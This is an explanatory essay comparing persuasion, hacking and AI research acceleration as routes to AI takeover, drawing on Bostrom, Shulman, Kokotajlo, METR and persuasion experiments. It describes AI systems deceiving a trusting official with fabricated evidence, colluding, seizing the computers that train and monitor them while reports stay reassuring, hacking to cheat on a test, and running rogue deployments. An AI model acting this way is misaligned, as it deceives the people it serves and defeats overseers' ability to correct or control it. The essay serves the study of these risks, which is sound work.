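# Hacking and automated AI research as routes to AI takeover, compared with persuasion

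## Three routes by which an AI could gain power

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's major decisions against the will of the people affected. This definition excludes accidents from which people recover, however costly, and jobs that a government gives to software but can take back. No takeover has happened, so writing on the subject consists mostly of arguments about how one might happen and measurements of the abilities it would require. Three such abilities are persuading people, breaking into computers and speeding up AI research.

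Developers train a modern AI system with a program that gives it huge numbers of examples or tasks and gradually adjusts its internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Training uses a great deal of compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres, and running the finished system uses additional compute. An AI agent is a system that can use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and works through a task over many steps instead of answering a single question.

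### Who would hold the power

A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could gain power. So could a small group of people, such as the leadership of an AI company or a faction within a government, whose AI systems do work that once needed the cooperation of thousands. Strictly speaking, only the first case is an AI takeover, because in the second the AI systems obey their owners and power passes from some people to others.

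Both cases involve much the same abilities, and writers often treat them together. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo listed ways of reaching a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. In one, the AI systems need no goals of their own. A company or government project that dismisses the danger uses its latest tools to win the argument about safety, and nobody can then correct the mistake.

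### How large a lead is enough

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough that its holder can overcome all opposition. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, distinguished this advantage from a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A project could have the advantage and never use it to form a singleton.

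How large a lead is needed depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, points out that a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. Grace added that all the copies of an AI might together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different companies and countries control them. This caution applies to any measurement of AI ability.

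Readers of Grace's summary tested the idea against the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men brought down states of millions. One reader objected that disease had contributed to the conquests, and another that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find local allies too. He suggested that a takeover could look like a world war between human factions rather than a war between robots and humans, with an AI advising one side and somehow in charge when the fighting stops.

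Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wrote a dissent for the same page, doubted that any small group would get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread. A small team with a lead still does its further research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the lead is big enough to make up for the team's size. By his reckoning, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world. (The factor shrinks as budgets grow: on the same reckoning a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a factor of about 100.)

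One reader replied that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can steal from it fast enough. Christiano answered that the thief would then have to be better at theft than everyone else, and that he thought others were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder the world without serious consequences. He conceded that the world of 2014 was so unprepared that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in open conflict, but wrote that he would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. This exchange contains much of the disagreement between people who worry about research acceleration, who imagine an AI that outgrows everyone else, and people who worry about hacking, who imagine one that takes what others have built. Christiano's doubts about theft rest on a forecast about defences that we can now check.

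### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom broke down the abilities that might win such an advantage into six "cognitive superpowers". Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014) lists them with their uses:

- intelligence amplification, with which an AI improves its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for gaining support, steering what people do and escaping human control;
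- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure, and again for escaping control;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning the money that the rest would cost.

An ability counts as "super" here only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that beats the best human hacker, or even the best national hacking agency, would still fall short. The usual threshold for superpersuasion is lower, requiring only persuasive ability well beyond that of the most persuasive humans.

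The three routes come from this list. Persuasion is a more neutral name for social manipulation, and means changing what people believe or do through communication, whether honest or manipulative. Hacking, which specialists often call cyber-offence, means finding and using weaknesses in computer systems without permission. Research acceleration roughly corresponds to intelligence amplification. Bostrom pictured a single "seed AI" improving itself, but the version that people can measure today is AI systems speeding up progress in AI capabilities by doing part of the research and engineering at the companies that build them. Technology research then turns a lead in AI into weapons or other hard power. Strategizing and economic productivity help along any route, so they aren't separate routes here.

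Bostrom also put the abilities in an order. In his sample scenario, researchers build a system that becomes steadily more useful for improving itself. Eventually it does most of that work, and recursive self-improvement begins, with AI systems building better AI systems that then do the same. The AI may then gain whichever abilities it still lacks. It prepares in secret, acting cooperative and escaping human control if it needs to, then carries out its plan openly. In this scenario, persuasion and hacking result from accelerated research. They could also accelerate research themselves, since an AI could steal money or computers to support it and persuade researchers to join.

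The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, disputed the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Perhaps, he wrote, a supercomputer will be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection applies most strongly to research acceleration. Persuasion and hacking give an AI immediate control over people and machines, but research acceleration directly yields only a smarter AI, and some person or system must still use that intelligence to gain control over people and things.

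### How the routes differ

| Route | What it acts on | What it needs at the start | How visible it is | How fast others can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Minds | Contact with people, above all with people who hold power | Its targets see the messages but may miss the purpose | Gradually, as people and institutions learn to distrust it |
| Hacking | Machines | A network connection and skill | Possibly invisible until the intruder acts | Quickly once defenders know the flaw, if owners install the repair |
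| Research acceleration | The AI's own abilities | Large amounts of compute and a role inside an AI developer | Known to the developer; outsiders may learn of it late | Rivals can copy methods, but a fast enough leader pulls away |

None of the routes requires an army or a factory at the outset. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI and its risks, gave a general reason for this in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. An AI with plenty of thinking ability and few possessions will favour actions that depend on knowledge. For example, better software speeds up every chip already running, while a better chip design helps only once new chips are made.

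The routes still differ in what an AI needs to start. Persuasion might need surprisingly little. Kokotajlo observed that an unaligned AI would not have to control a president. It might only have to convince the authorities to ignore a small group of safety researchers when plenty of respected people were already saying that the safety measures worked. Research acceleration needs the most, since experiments take compute, but the AI's developer provides the compute and assigns the AI to the work because it wants faster research. A misaligned AI could therefore go a long way down this route without doing anything forbidden that an overseer could detect.

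People can resist an attempt to gain power only if they notice it. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, large projects are easy to monitor, but small ones designed to be secret could be hard to trace. The authorities may also fail to understand what a large project is doing, for instance if firms and academics resist the suggestion that their research is dangerous. Hacking is more worrying because, in Shulman's account, people could lose control of the computers that run and supervise an AI while every report from those computers was still reassuring.

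The routes differ most in how their targets respond. People argue back, talk to each other and grow suspicious, and laws and institutions change with them. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion technology to improve slowly and defences to improve with it, so that society's collective ability to work out what is true would get worse, but not massively worse. He was writing about tools used by humans, and he gave no measurements to support his expectation.

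Hacking may give an AI power less gradually. A participant in the *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a discussion among AI safety researchers, argued that it has a threshold. An AI with a low chance of taking over other people's computers will probably get caught, so attempts are rare and fail. Above some level of skill, each success gives the AI more computing power for the next attempt, and the whole plan becomes feasible at once. If this is right, there might be few failures to learn from beforehand. Other participants were less sure. One pointed out that weaker AI systems would already have exploited the easiest targets, and another wondered whether the AI could reach a second computing centre before anyone detected it in the first. Both replies depend on how much defenders can see of weaker systems' hacking and learn from it.

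Research acceleration has no target in the same sense, but rival developers and governments must adapt to a lead that keeps changing. In Bostrom's examples of past technology races, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. He argued that if progress speeds up, even a close second could be far inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence, because a gap of a few months would contain much more progress.

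### Two claims about neglect and risk

Some writers hold that hacking and research acceleration get less attention than they deserve. A related claim is that estimates of takeover risk are too low when they omit these routes. Both claims appear in scattered, partial statements by people who were arguing about different things, and neither originates in a single text.

In the Patel interview, Shulman complained that people seldom describe the mechanisms of a takeover in concrete detail, and he put cyber attacks first among those he wanted to describe. The participant who proposed the threshold in the 2019 thread complained more narrowly that essays by Christiano and by the research group AI Impacts, which argued against a sudden jump in AI capabilities, did not mention hacking as a possible cause of one. Another participant replied that Kaj Sotala had published a similar argument in 2012,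 and again with Roman Yampolskiy in 2015.

Kokotajlo's list of roads to a point of no return, in his essay on GDP, has a similar gap. Its nine entries include persuasion tools, runaway automation of research and development, and a final "unknown unknowns", but not hacking, although hacking could be part of the entry on political and military takeover. In a 2026 post, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research connected the two supposedly neglected routes. AI systems had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test, and Redwood warned that systems with the same kind of misalignment would go on to launch recursive self-improvement. One reader found the post useful but objected to the leap from that incident to an eventual takeover.

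It is hard to argue that research acceleration has been neglected as an idea. Bostrom listed both routes in 2014 and built his takeover sequence around self-improvement. It could still be neglected in researchers' experiments, companies' safety rules or stories about takeover. The stories offer mixed evidence. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents persuasion as only one of many possible narratives, while Alex Kastner replaced a military coup in his own scenario with a gradual political rise through persuasion.

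The closest thing to an argument for the claim about risk is again in Kokotajlo's essay. He reasoned that because there are several ways to reach a point of no return, it is more likely that at least one of them happens early, before AI speeds up economic growth. This reasoning carries over to an estimate of takeover risk only if the estimate was built up route by route, because an estimate of the overall chance of takeover by any means, even a bad one, already covers every route.

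It also matters how separate the routes are. Kokotajlo thought that the strategically important skills might be closely related and arrive together, or might arrive years apart. If they arrive together, an AI that could gain power by hacking could probably also do so by persuasion or research, so adding hacking to the list would raise the estimate very little. If they arrive years apart, the first one could decide the outcome, and an estimate that omits it could be far too low.

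## Persuasion: the argument and the experiments

An AI that gained power by persuasion would have to pass through four stages. First, it would need access to people, either the public or a few people who hold power. Second, it would have to change what some of them believe or want. Third, those people would have to make decisions in the AI's favour, such as giving it a budget, loosening the checks on it or ignoring a critic. Fourth, those decisions would together have to give the AI control that people could not take back if they regretted it.

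Arguments about persuasion usually concentrate on the second stage, although the fourth may be harder. A government that takes an AI's advice can stop taking it, and the AI depends on humans while they still run the power stations and the armed forces. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, asked what an AI would do with its influence if it could not yet run a civilisation without people. Another replied that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved AI safety, speed up the deployment of robots that could do the work, and then take over. In this scenario, the AI uses persuasion to gain time and permission until the robots can make its control permanent.

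*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), another online essay, imagines the middle stages in a government office. A politician has relied on an AI adviser for some time and found it usually right. They once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now reports that one of the politician's longtime human advisers is secretly undermining them. AI systems have fabricated or amplified much of the evidence for this, which includes absences noticed by the chief of staff, a think-tank report criticising the adviser's record, and angry emails from constituents. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest arguments available.

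The people in this story have benefited from trusting the AI, and its one lie looks exactly like its good advice, not like a sales pitch. The essay claims only that such an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could make them believe that 1+1=3. It also assumes that the AI is misaligned, that other AI systems collude with it and that nobody has taken precautions.

### Arguments that AI could out-persuade people

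Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on persuasion tools, which he labelled speculation, mostly concerns tools that already existed and could improve: software that tests propaganda on different audiences, feeds that choose people's news, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader. He gave several reasons why these tools might improve faster than the defences against them. They benefit directly from progress in language models and do not need human-level general intelligence. They can also learn continually from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists had slow and noisy evidence of what worked.

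He nevertheless expected gradual change. He worried about a world with fewer, stronger ideologies that hold their followers more tightly. He thought small improvements would matter, and that a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal. He put a 5% probability on this problem being more important than AI alignment.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on the AI 2027 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, defended the bolder possibility of superpersuasion, meaning that AI could become more persuasive than any human. He argued that persuasion is an ordinary skill and that there is no reason for it to stop at the level of the best humans. Charisma seems to follow a bell curve, with a few people such as Bill Clinton far out at one end, whereas a natural limit near that level would leave many gifted people crowded just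 below it. How far out the most charismatic people are depends on how many humans there are. Similarly, Usain Bolt is the fastest of billions of people but far slower than physics allows. Alexander only "weakly" predicted superpersuasion, and he thought the scenario would turn out much the same without it.

The bell curve is a good reason to doubt that the best humans mark the limit of persuasive ability, but we can't infer from it how much an AI would gain by surpassing them. Persuasion also depends on the listener, and someone with firm interests may refuse even the best speaker. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspected that superhuman persuasion would arrive long after superhuman mathematics. Persuading others has helped people have children for a very long time, so evolution has probably optimised the human mind for it far more than for proving theorems.

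The essay argues that an AI would hardly need to exceed human ability. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each gained control of a state, and an AI that wanted factories and weapons built would need no more power than twentieth-century dictators had. It could back several ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and wait years for a crisis. It might also start with the head of an AI company, who already expects good things from AI and whose products reach almost a billion people.

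These examples show that persuasion and political skill can win control of a country under the right conditions, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could do it reliably. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, and the successful ones also had help from parties, soldiers and wars. An AI that sponsors many candidates improves its odds, but each failed candidate might reveal the sponsor.

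### What one conversation can do

Many psychologists used to think that people believe conspiracy theories because doing so satisfies a need, which would make counterevidence almost useless. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this idea on 2,190 believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. Among participants whose theory it argued against, belief in the theory fell by about a fifth. On a scale from 0 to 100, it fell 16.8 points further than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points further in the second.

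*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their data, as Retraction Watch reported in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They posted corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%.

In that experiment the AI argued for the truth, which an AI seeking power often would not do. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Among 3,996 Americans, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the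 case against. However, later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

Personal information might make an AI more persuasive still. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) arranged short debates in which 820 people faced either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than with a human debater. For example, a 50% chance with a human would become about 64% with the AI. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. The estimates were rough because there were only 150 debates in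 each condition.

In a far larger set of experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. Their paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, reports that a conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, compared with a control group. Using personal information about the participant added little, never more than one point. They estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

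The same experiments tested what makes a model more persuasive. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points. Differences in the later stages of training mattered more, with two versions of GPT-4o scoring 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to pick the most promising of a dozen possible replies, which is close to the learning from experience that Kokotajlo worried about. This added 2.3 points to the openly available models and less than one point to the leading commercial ones. These results fit his forecast of gradual progress better than a forecast of sudden superpersuasion.

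Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims. Nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracies do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to use facts.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Whether AI persuades better than people depends on which people it is compared with. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models outperformed real campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more skilled human persuaders.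 Its four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It beat the tournament's best by 5.6 points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the members of the public by 8.2. After 43 of the debaters practised with the same AI in two four-hour sessions, they came back and still trailed by 4.1 points.

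The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more text in less time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced nearly 300 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, its lead disappeared.

The human persuaders within each group differed very little from one another. The highest estimate for any individual person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. By Alexander's bell curve reasoning, such similar results suggest a ceiling. But the ceiling seems to have been how fast a person can think and type, which did not limit the AI.

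It is debatable whether a lead of four points over the best human counts as "well beyond" human ability, but it falls far short of Bostrom's standard, which requires outdoing the rest of civilisation combined. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested, and that humans might be more persuasive in speech or face to face. A friend or colleague also has a standing with the listener that a stranger in a text chat lacks.

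### How long the effects last

If an AI needs people to stay on its side for years, its persuasion has to last. Follow-up surveys differ widely on how quickly persuasion fades.

| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | What was left of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing against conspiracy beliefs (Costello and colleagues, 2024) | 2 months | No significant fading |
| Political opinions, GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
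| Political opinions, AI persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Political opinions, human persuaders (same experiments) | 5 to 10 months | Nothing detectable |
| Charity donations (same experiments) | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The conspiracy result is the exception, perhaps because people remember a good refutation of one particular belief, whereas they keep hearing arguments from the other side about taxes or housing. For political opinions, at least, one conversation does not produce lasting converts. An AI could talk to the same person repeatedly, but these experiments did not test whether that would sustain or increase the effect.

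If persuasion wears off, that protects people less when the decision it led to is hard to reverse. An official who is convinced for one week can sign a contract, share a password or dismiss a critic in that time.

### From an opinion to a transfer of power

Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI about one of eight real petitions. To sign, participants had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. Conversations with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

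The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Packing a conversation with facts about the issue worked best for changing opinions and worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that wanted political allies might therefore gain more by mobilising its existing sympathisers than by converting its opponents.

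Donations followed a similar pattern to signatures. In the last of the four experiments with skilled humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

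These results are far from showing that an AI could persuade an official to give up power. A signature takes a minute and a donation costs at most a pound, whereas an official who hands over authority may lose a career or break the law. The official also has colleagues, lawyers and rivals who will ask why, and in most governments no single person can give away very much power. An average shift of ten points across thousands of people might mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so it doesn't show whether an AI could persuade the particular minister it needed.

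An AI's chance of succeeding through persuasion depends heavily on how many people have to agree. If it needs five officials to agree, and each independently has a 50% chance of giving in, it succeeds about 3% of the time. If it needs only one of twenty officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of giving in, it succeeds about 64% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the cases explains why people can look at the same experiments and disagree about the danger. Those who worry about persuasion tend to imagine a single weak point, such as the head of an AI company, while those who don't tend to imagine institutions in which many people must consent. Even when one official is enough, the AI would probably have to approach many before one agreed, and any of the others could raise the alarm.

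### Scarce attention

Participants in nearly all these experiments were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

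The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the opinions had been votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1 percentage point of the vote and the open conversation 21 points. (The 1-point estimate is too small to distinguish from zero.)

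The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case because the payment came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen a topic with many natural openings and added features to create more, but the payment still never came up for 40% of users. Those who did hear the argument changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Compared with the control group, users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

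This is the best available evidence against a takeover by mass persuasion through everyday chatbots. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was limited because the instructions were deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models specifically to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. They also point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election. However, an election normally replaces one set of humans with another, so an AI that swung one would still need the winners to do what it wanted.

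The result applies less well to an AI that an official trusts as an adviser. The covert chatbot struggled because people rarely raised the subject it was meant to argue about. An official who asks an assistant to summarise a bill or compare two policies has already raised the subject, and considering the answer is part of the official's job. Such assistants are now entering government. In January 2026, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the US defence secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

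### How people and rival systems might resist

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who believed in something like "an efficient market for power". The friend thought that any easy way to win power has already been tried, and that society, unlike a computer, resists anything new.

The experiments offer this view mixed support. Velez's users grew a little wary of a chatbot with a hidden agenda, and corrections reversed the conspiracy beliefs that an AI had created. But participants in the contest between AI and skilled humans were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims they heard. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive. A friendly manner may lower people's guard further. *Chatty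 chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it was wrong. Tools for checking its answers helped to restore their scepticism.

Institutions can adapt even if individuals do not. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion must appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can send it the same questions over time and check whether its answers change. This should work well for a public chatbot that treats millions of users alike, but less well for an AI that lies once, to one person, on a government network that outsiders cannot test.

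Other AI systems could also argue back. If every party, company and ministry has a persuasive AI, none of them gains much over the others, and rivals can expose a false claim made by one system. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that this would be enough. The rivals might cooperate with each other, or might never see the lie. An official who saw two trusted systems accuse each other might just pick one, or dismiss the dispute as a mistake. Officials who distrusted AI altogether would work more slowly and fall behind those who relied on it. The essay recommends placing AI systems where they can catch each other's lies and keeping copies of one system from sharing a memory across the whole government. A rival system can protect people only if they hear from it too, which a government can arrange in advance.

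Some users already form attachments to chatbots that harm them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* cites cases of "AI psychosis", in which people act in a chatbot's interest and some wreck their own lives for no gain, and argues from them that a more capable system could recruit many helpers. These cases show that long contact can affect a few people in ways that a ten-minute experiment would not reveal, but they do not show that an AI could choose whom to affect or what those people would do. One commenter observed that security experts and engineers, whose help would be most useful, seemed unusually resistant to such attachments.

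An experiment closer to the takeover scenario would follow officials or managers who rely on one AI assistant for months, and measure whether the assistant could change a high-stakes decision while colleagues and rival systems argued against the change. No experiment so far has come close to doing this. The existing experiments suggest that a takeover by covert mass persuasion is unlikely with present systems, but they are much weaker evidence against the risk from an AI adviser whom a powerful person consults every day.

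## How hacking could give an AI power

Unlike persuasion, hacking doesn't require anyone's agreement, because a computer carries out an intruder's commands just as it does its owner's. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman said hacking was the part of a takeover that most deserves attention. His main reason was that people train, monitor and stop AI systems with software, and an AI might gain control of the computers that run it.

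### Losing control of the computers

Shulman reasoned backwards from the end of a takeover. An AI that commands armed robots or governs territory has already done many things its developers would have penalised in training, so their controls must have failed earlier. Those controls all run on computers. They include the program that adjusts the AI's weights (the internal numbers it acquires in training), the tools researchers use to examine those weights, and the checks on what the AI does on the internet. If AI systems took over the computers, none of these controls would work.

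This could happen early, while test results still looked good. The developers would continue expanding the AI's abilities to cure diseases or keep up with a rival country, and this would strengthen a system they no longer controlled. Shulman therefore thinks people could lose the contest well before anything violent happens.

Shulman said his scenario did not require the AI to escape. It could stay on the servers where its developer had put it, while the developer paid for the electricity and bought more chips.

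Hacking also fits his general point that an AI with few possessions will favour actions that depend on knowledge. He added that "our cybersecurity is worse than our physical security by a lot".

The argument about controls assumes that the AI systems are good enough at hacking to take over well-guarded machines, and that they act together. Many safety plans use some AI systems to police others, but in Shulman's scenario all of them aim to take over and seize the same opportunity. If one independent monitor stayed honest and people listened to it, they would hear a report that contradicted the reassuring ones.

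METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has examined a small version of this scenario at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' own AI agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security measures, but METR expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

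### What hacking could yield

Hacking is useful mostly for what an AI could gain by it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote that hacking would make other ways of gaining power easier, such as acquiring money, information or computing power. He also warned that it is hard for an AI that seeks power to actually get it, especially on a large scale. Each thing an AI could gain by hacking falls short of power in a different way.

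The simplest thing an AI could gain by hacking is money. Shulman's example was North Korea, whose government steals money around the world even though its hackers are far weaker than those of the United States or China. An AI could use stolen money to hire people to act for it in the physical world. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and regulations, and that some transactions require a person to go to a bank. Shulman granted that nobody could build a military on the scale of a nation's by stealing tens of billions of dollars, but he had smaller, quieter jobs in mind. An AI would also start without the territory and army that shelter North Korea's hackers from arrest.

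A copy of an AI's weights may be worth far more than money, because it contains everything the system learned in training. Shulman imagined a misaligned AI offering its services to a country that had fallen behind, in return for servers and workers. But weights are useless without chips to run them, and a large model needs many chips. The leading chips of 2023 each had about 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the 80 terabytes of weights in Shulman's illustration would fill about a thousand of them. Developers can distil a large model into a smaller one that runs on less hardware, but the smaller model loses some abilities.

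Stolen computing power would let an AI run more copies of itself, run them faster or train a successor. However, the machines' owners could repair or disconnect them. Carlsmith noted that computing power may be in high demand in an economy that depends on AI, so the owners would have reason to keep track of it. An AI also could not easily make its own chips, because chip factories cost billions of dollars.

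Information is easier to keep, because the owner of a stolen secret can't take it back. Shulman thought that an AI with great hacking ability would negotiate from a strong position, since it would know far more about the other side than a human negotiator does. But secrets alone don't give an AI power. A threat works only if its target gives in, and a stolen design is useless without somewhere to build it.

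Disrupting infrastructure could do the most harm, but it gives the attacker the least control. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations on their own are a credible path to catastrophe, and that AI risk advocates and military ethicists have paid them too little attention. It recommends keeping such agents away from rogue actors, researching ways to disable one that goes out of control, and backing up critical infrastructure with systems that do not depend on computers.

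A catastrophe of this kind would not necessarily be a takeover. Kaj Sotala uses "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to endanger human society but possibly too small to win control of the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), he considers an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths without taking over. An AI that blacked out a continent might also cut the power to its own servers, and the blackout would not force anyone to obey it.

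### From machines to territory

States have been hacking each other for about thirty years, and many political scientists doubt that they have gained much from it. *The Myth of Cyberwar* (Gartzke, 2013) argues that cyberwar alone cannot conquer anyone and usually cannot coerce them. *Making Sense of Cyberwar*, a Belfer Center brief on his argument, says that what matters is whether attackers can turn virtual harm into tangible benefits for themselves. A post on the website Lawfare explains why this is difficult. A capable country will retaliate against any serious attack, so a surprise cyberattack has no purpose unless an invasion follows, because otherwise it only angers and mobilises the enemy.

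Gartzke concluded that cyberwar favours countries that are already strong. By the same reasoning, an AI with no army is close to the weakest possible attacker. If it shut down a country's banks, it would mainly give the government a reason to hunt for it.

Russia's war against Ukraine has been the main test of these ideas. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) recounts that commentators disagreed beforehand about the role cyberwar would play. Some scholars expected hacking to increasingly do what tanks did in the twentieth century, while others expected it to accompany military force. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion, it still used tanks. Lennart Maschmeyer studied five major disruptive cyber operations that Russia had carried out in the conflict before that invasion. In the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*,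 he judged that such operations would have modest strategic value.

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that hackers face a conflict between speed, intensity and control. An intruder who hurries, or who tries to cause a large effect, tends to lose control over what happens. This is because a hacker works through somebody else's system and has to stay hidden there until the effect occurs. Maschmeyer wrote for Lawfare that once the victim finds the intrusion, fairly simple repairs can end it.

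Healey (2022) replied that this assessment ignored several key factors and understated what cyber operations could do. Maschmeyer (2022) answered that the trilemma applies wherever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that cyber operations work less well when the goal is more important and urgent. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar*, a 2026 review by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, still describes the strategic usefulness of cyber operations as contested.

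AI could loosen the trilemma by making operations faster. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks blames the slowness of American cyber operations on an organisation built around patience rather than on the technology. If that is right, AI agents that worked faster and needed no chain of approvals might carry out in hours what now takes weeks or months. But they would still have to remain hidden, and working faster can also mean making mistakes sooner.

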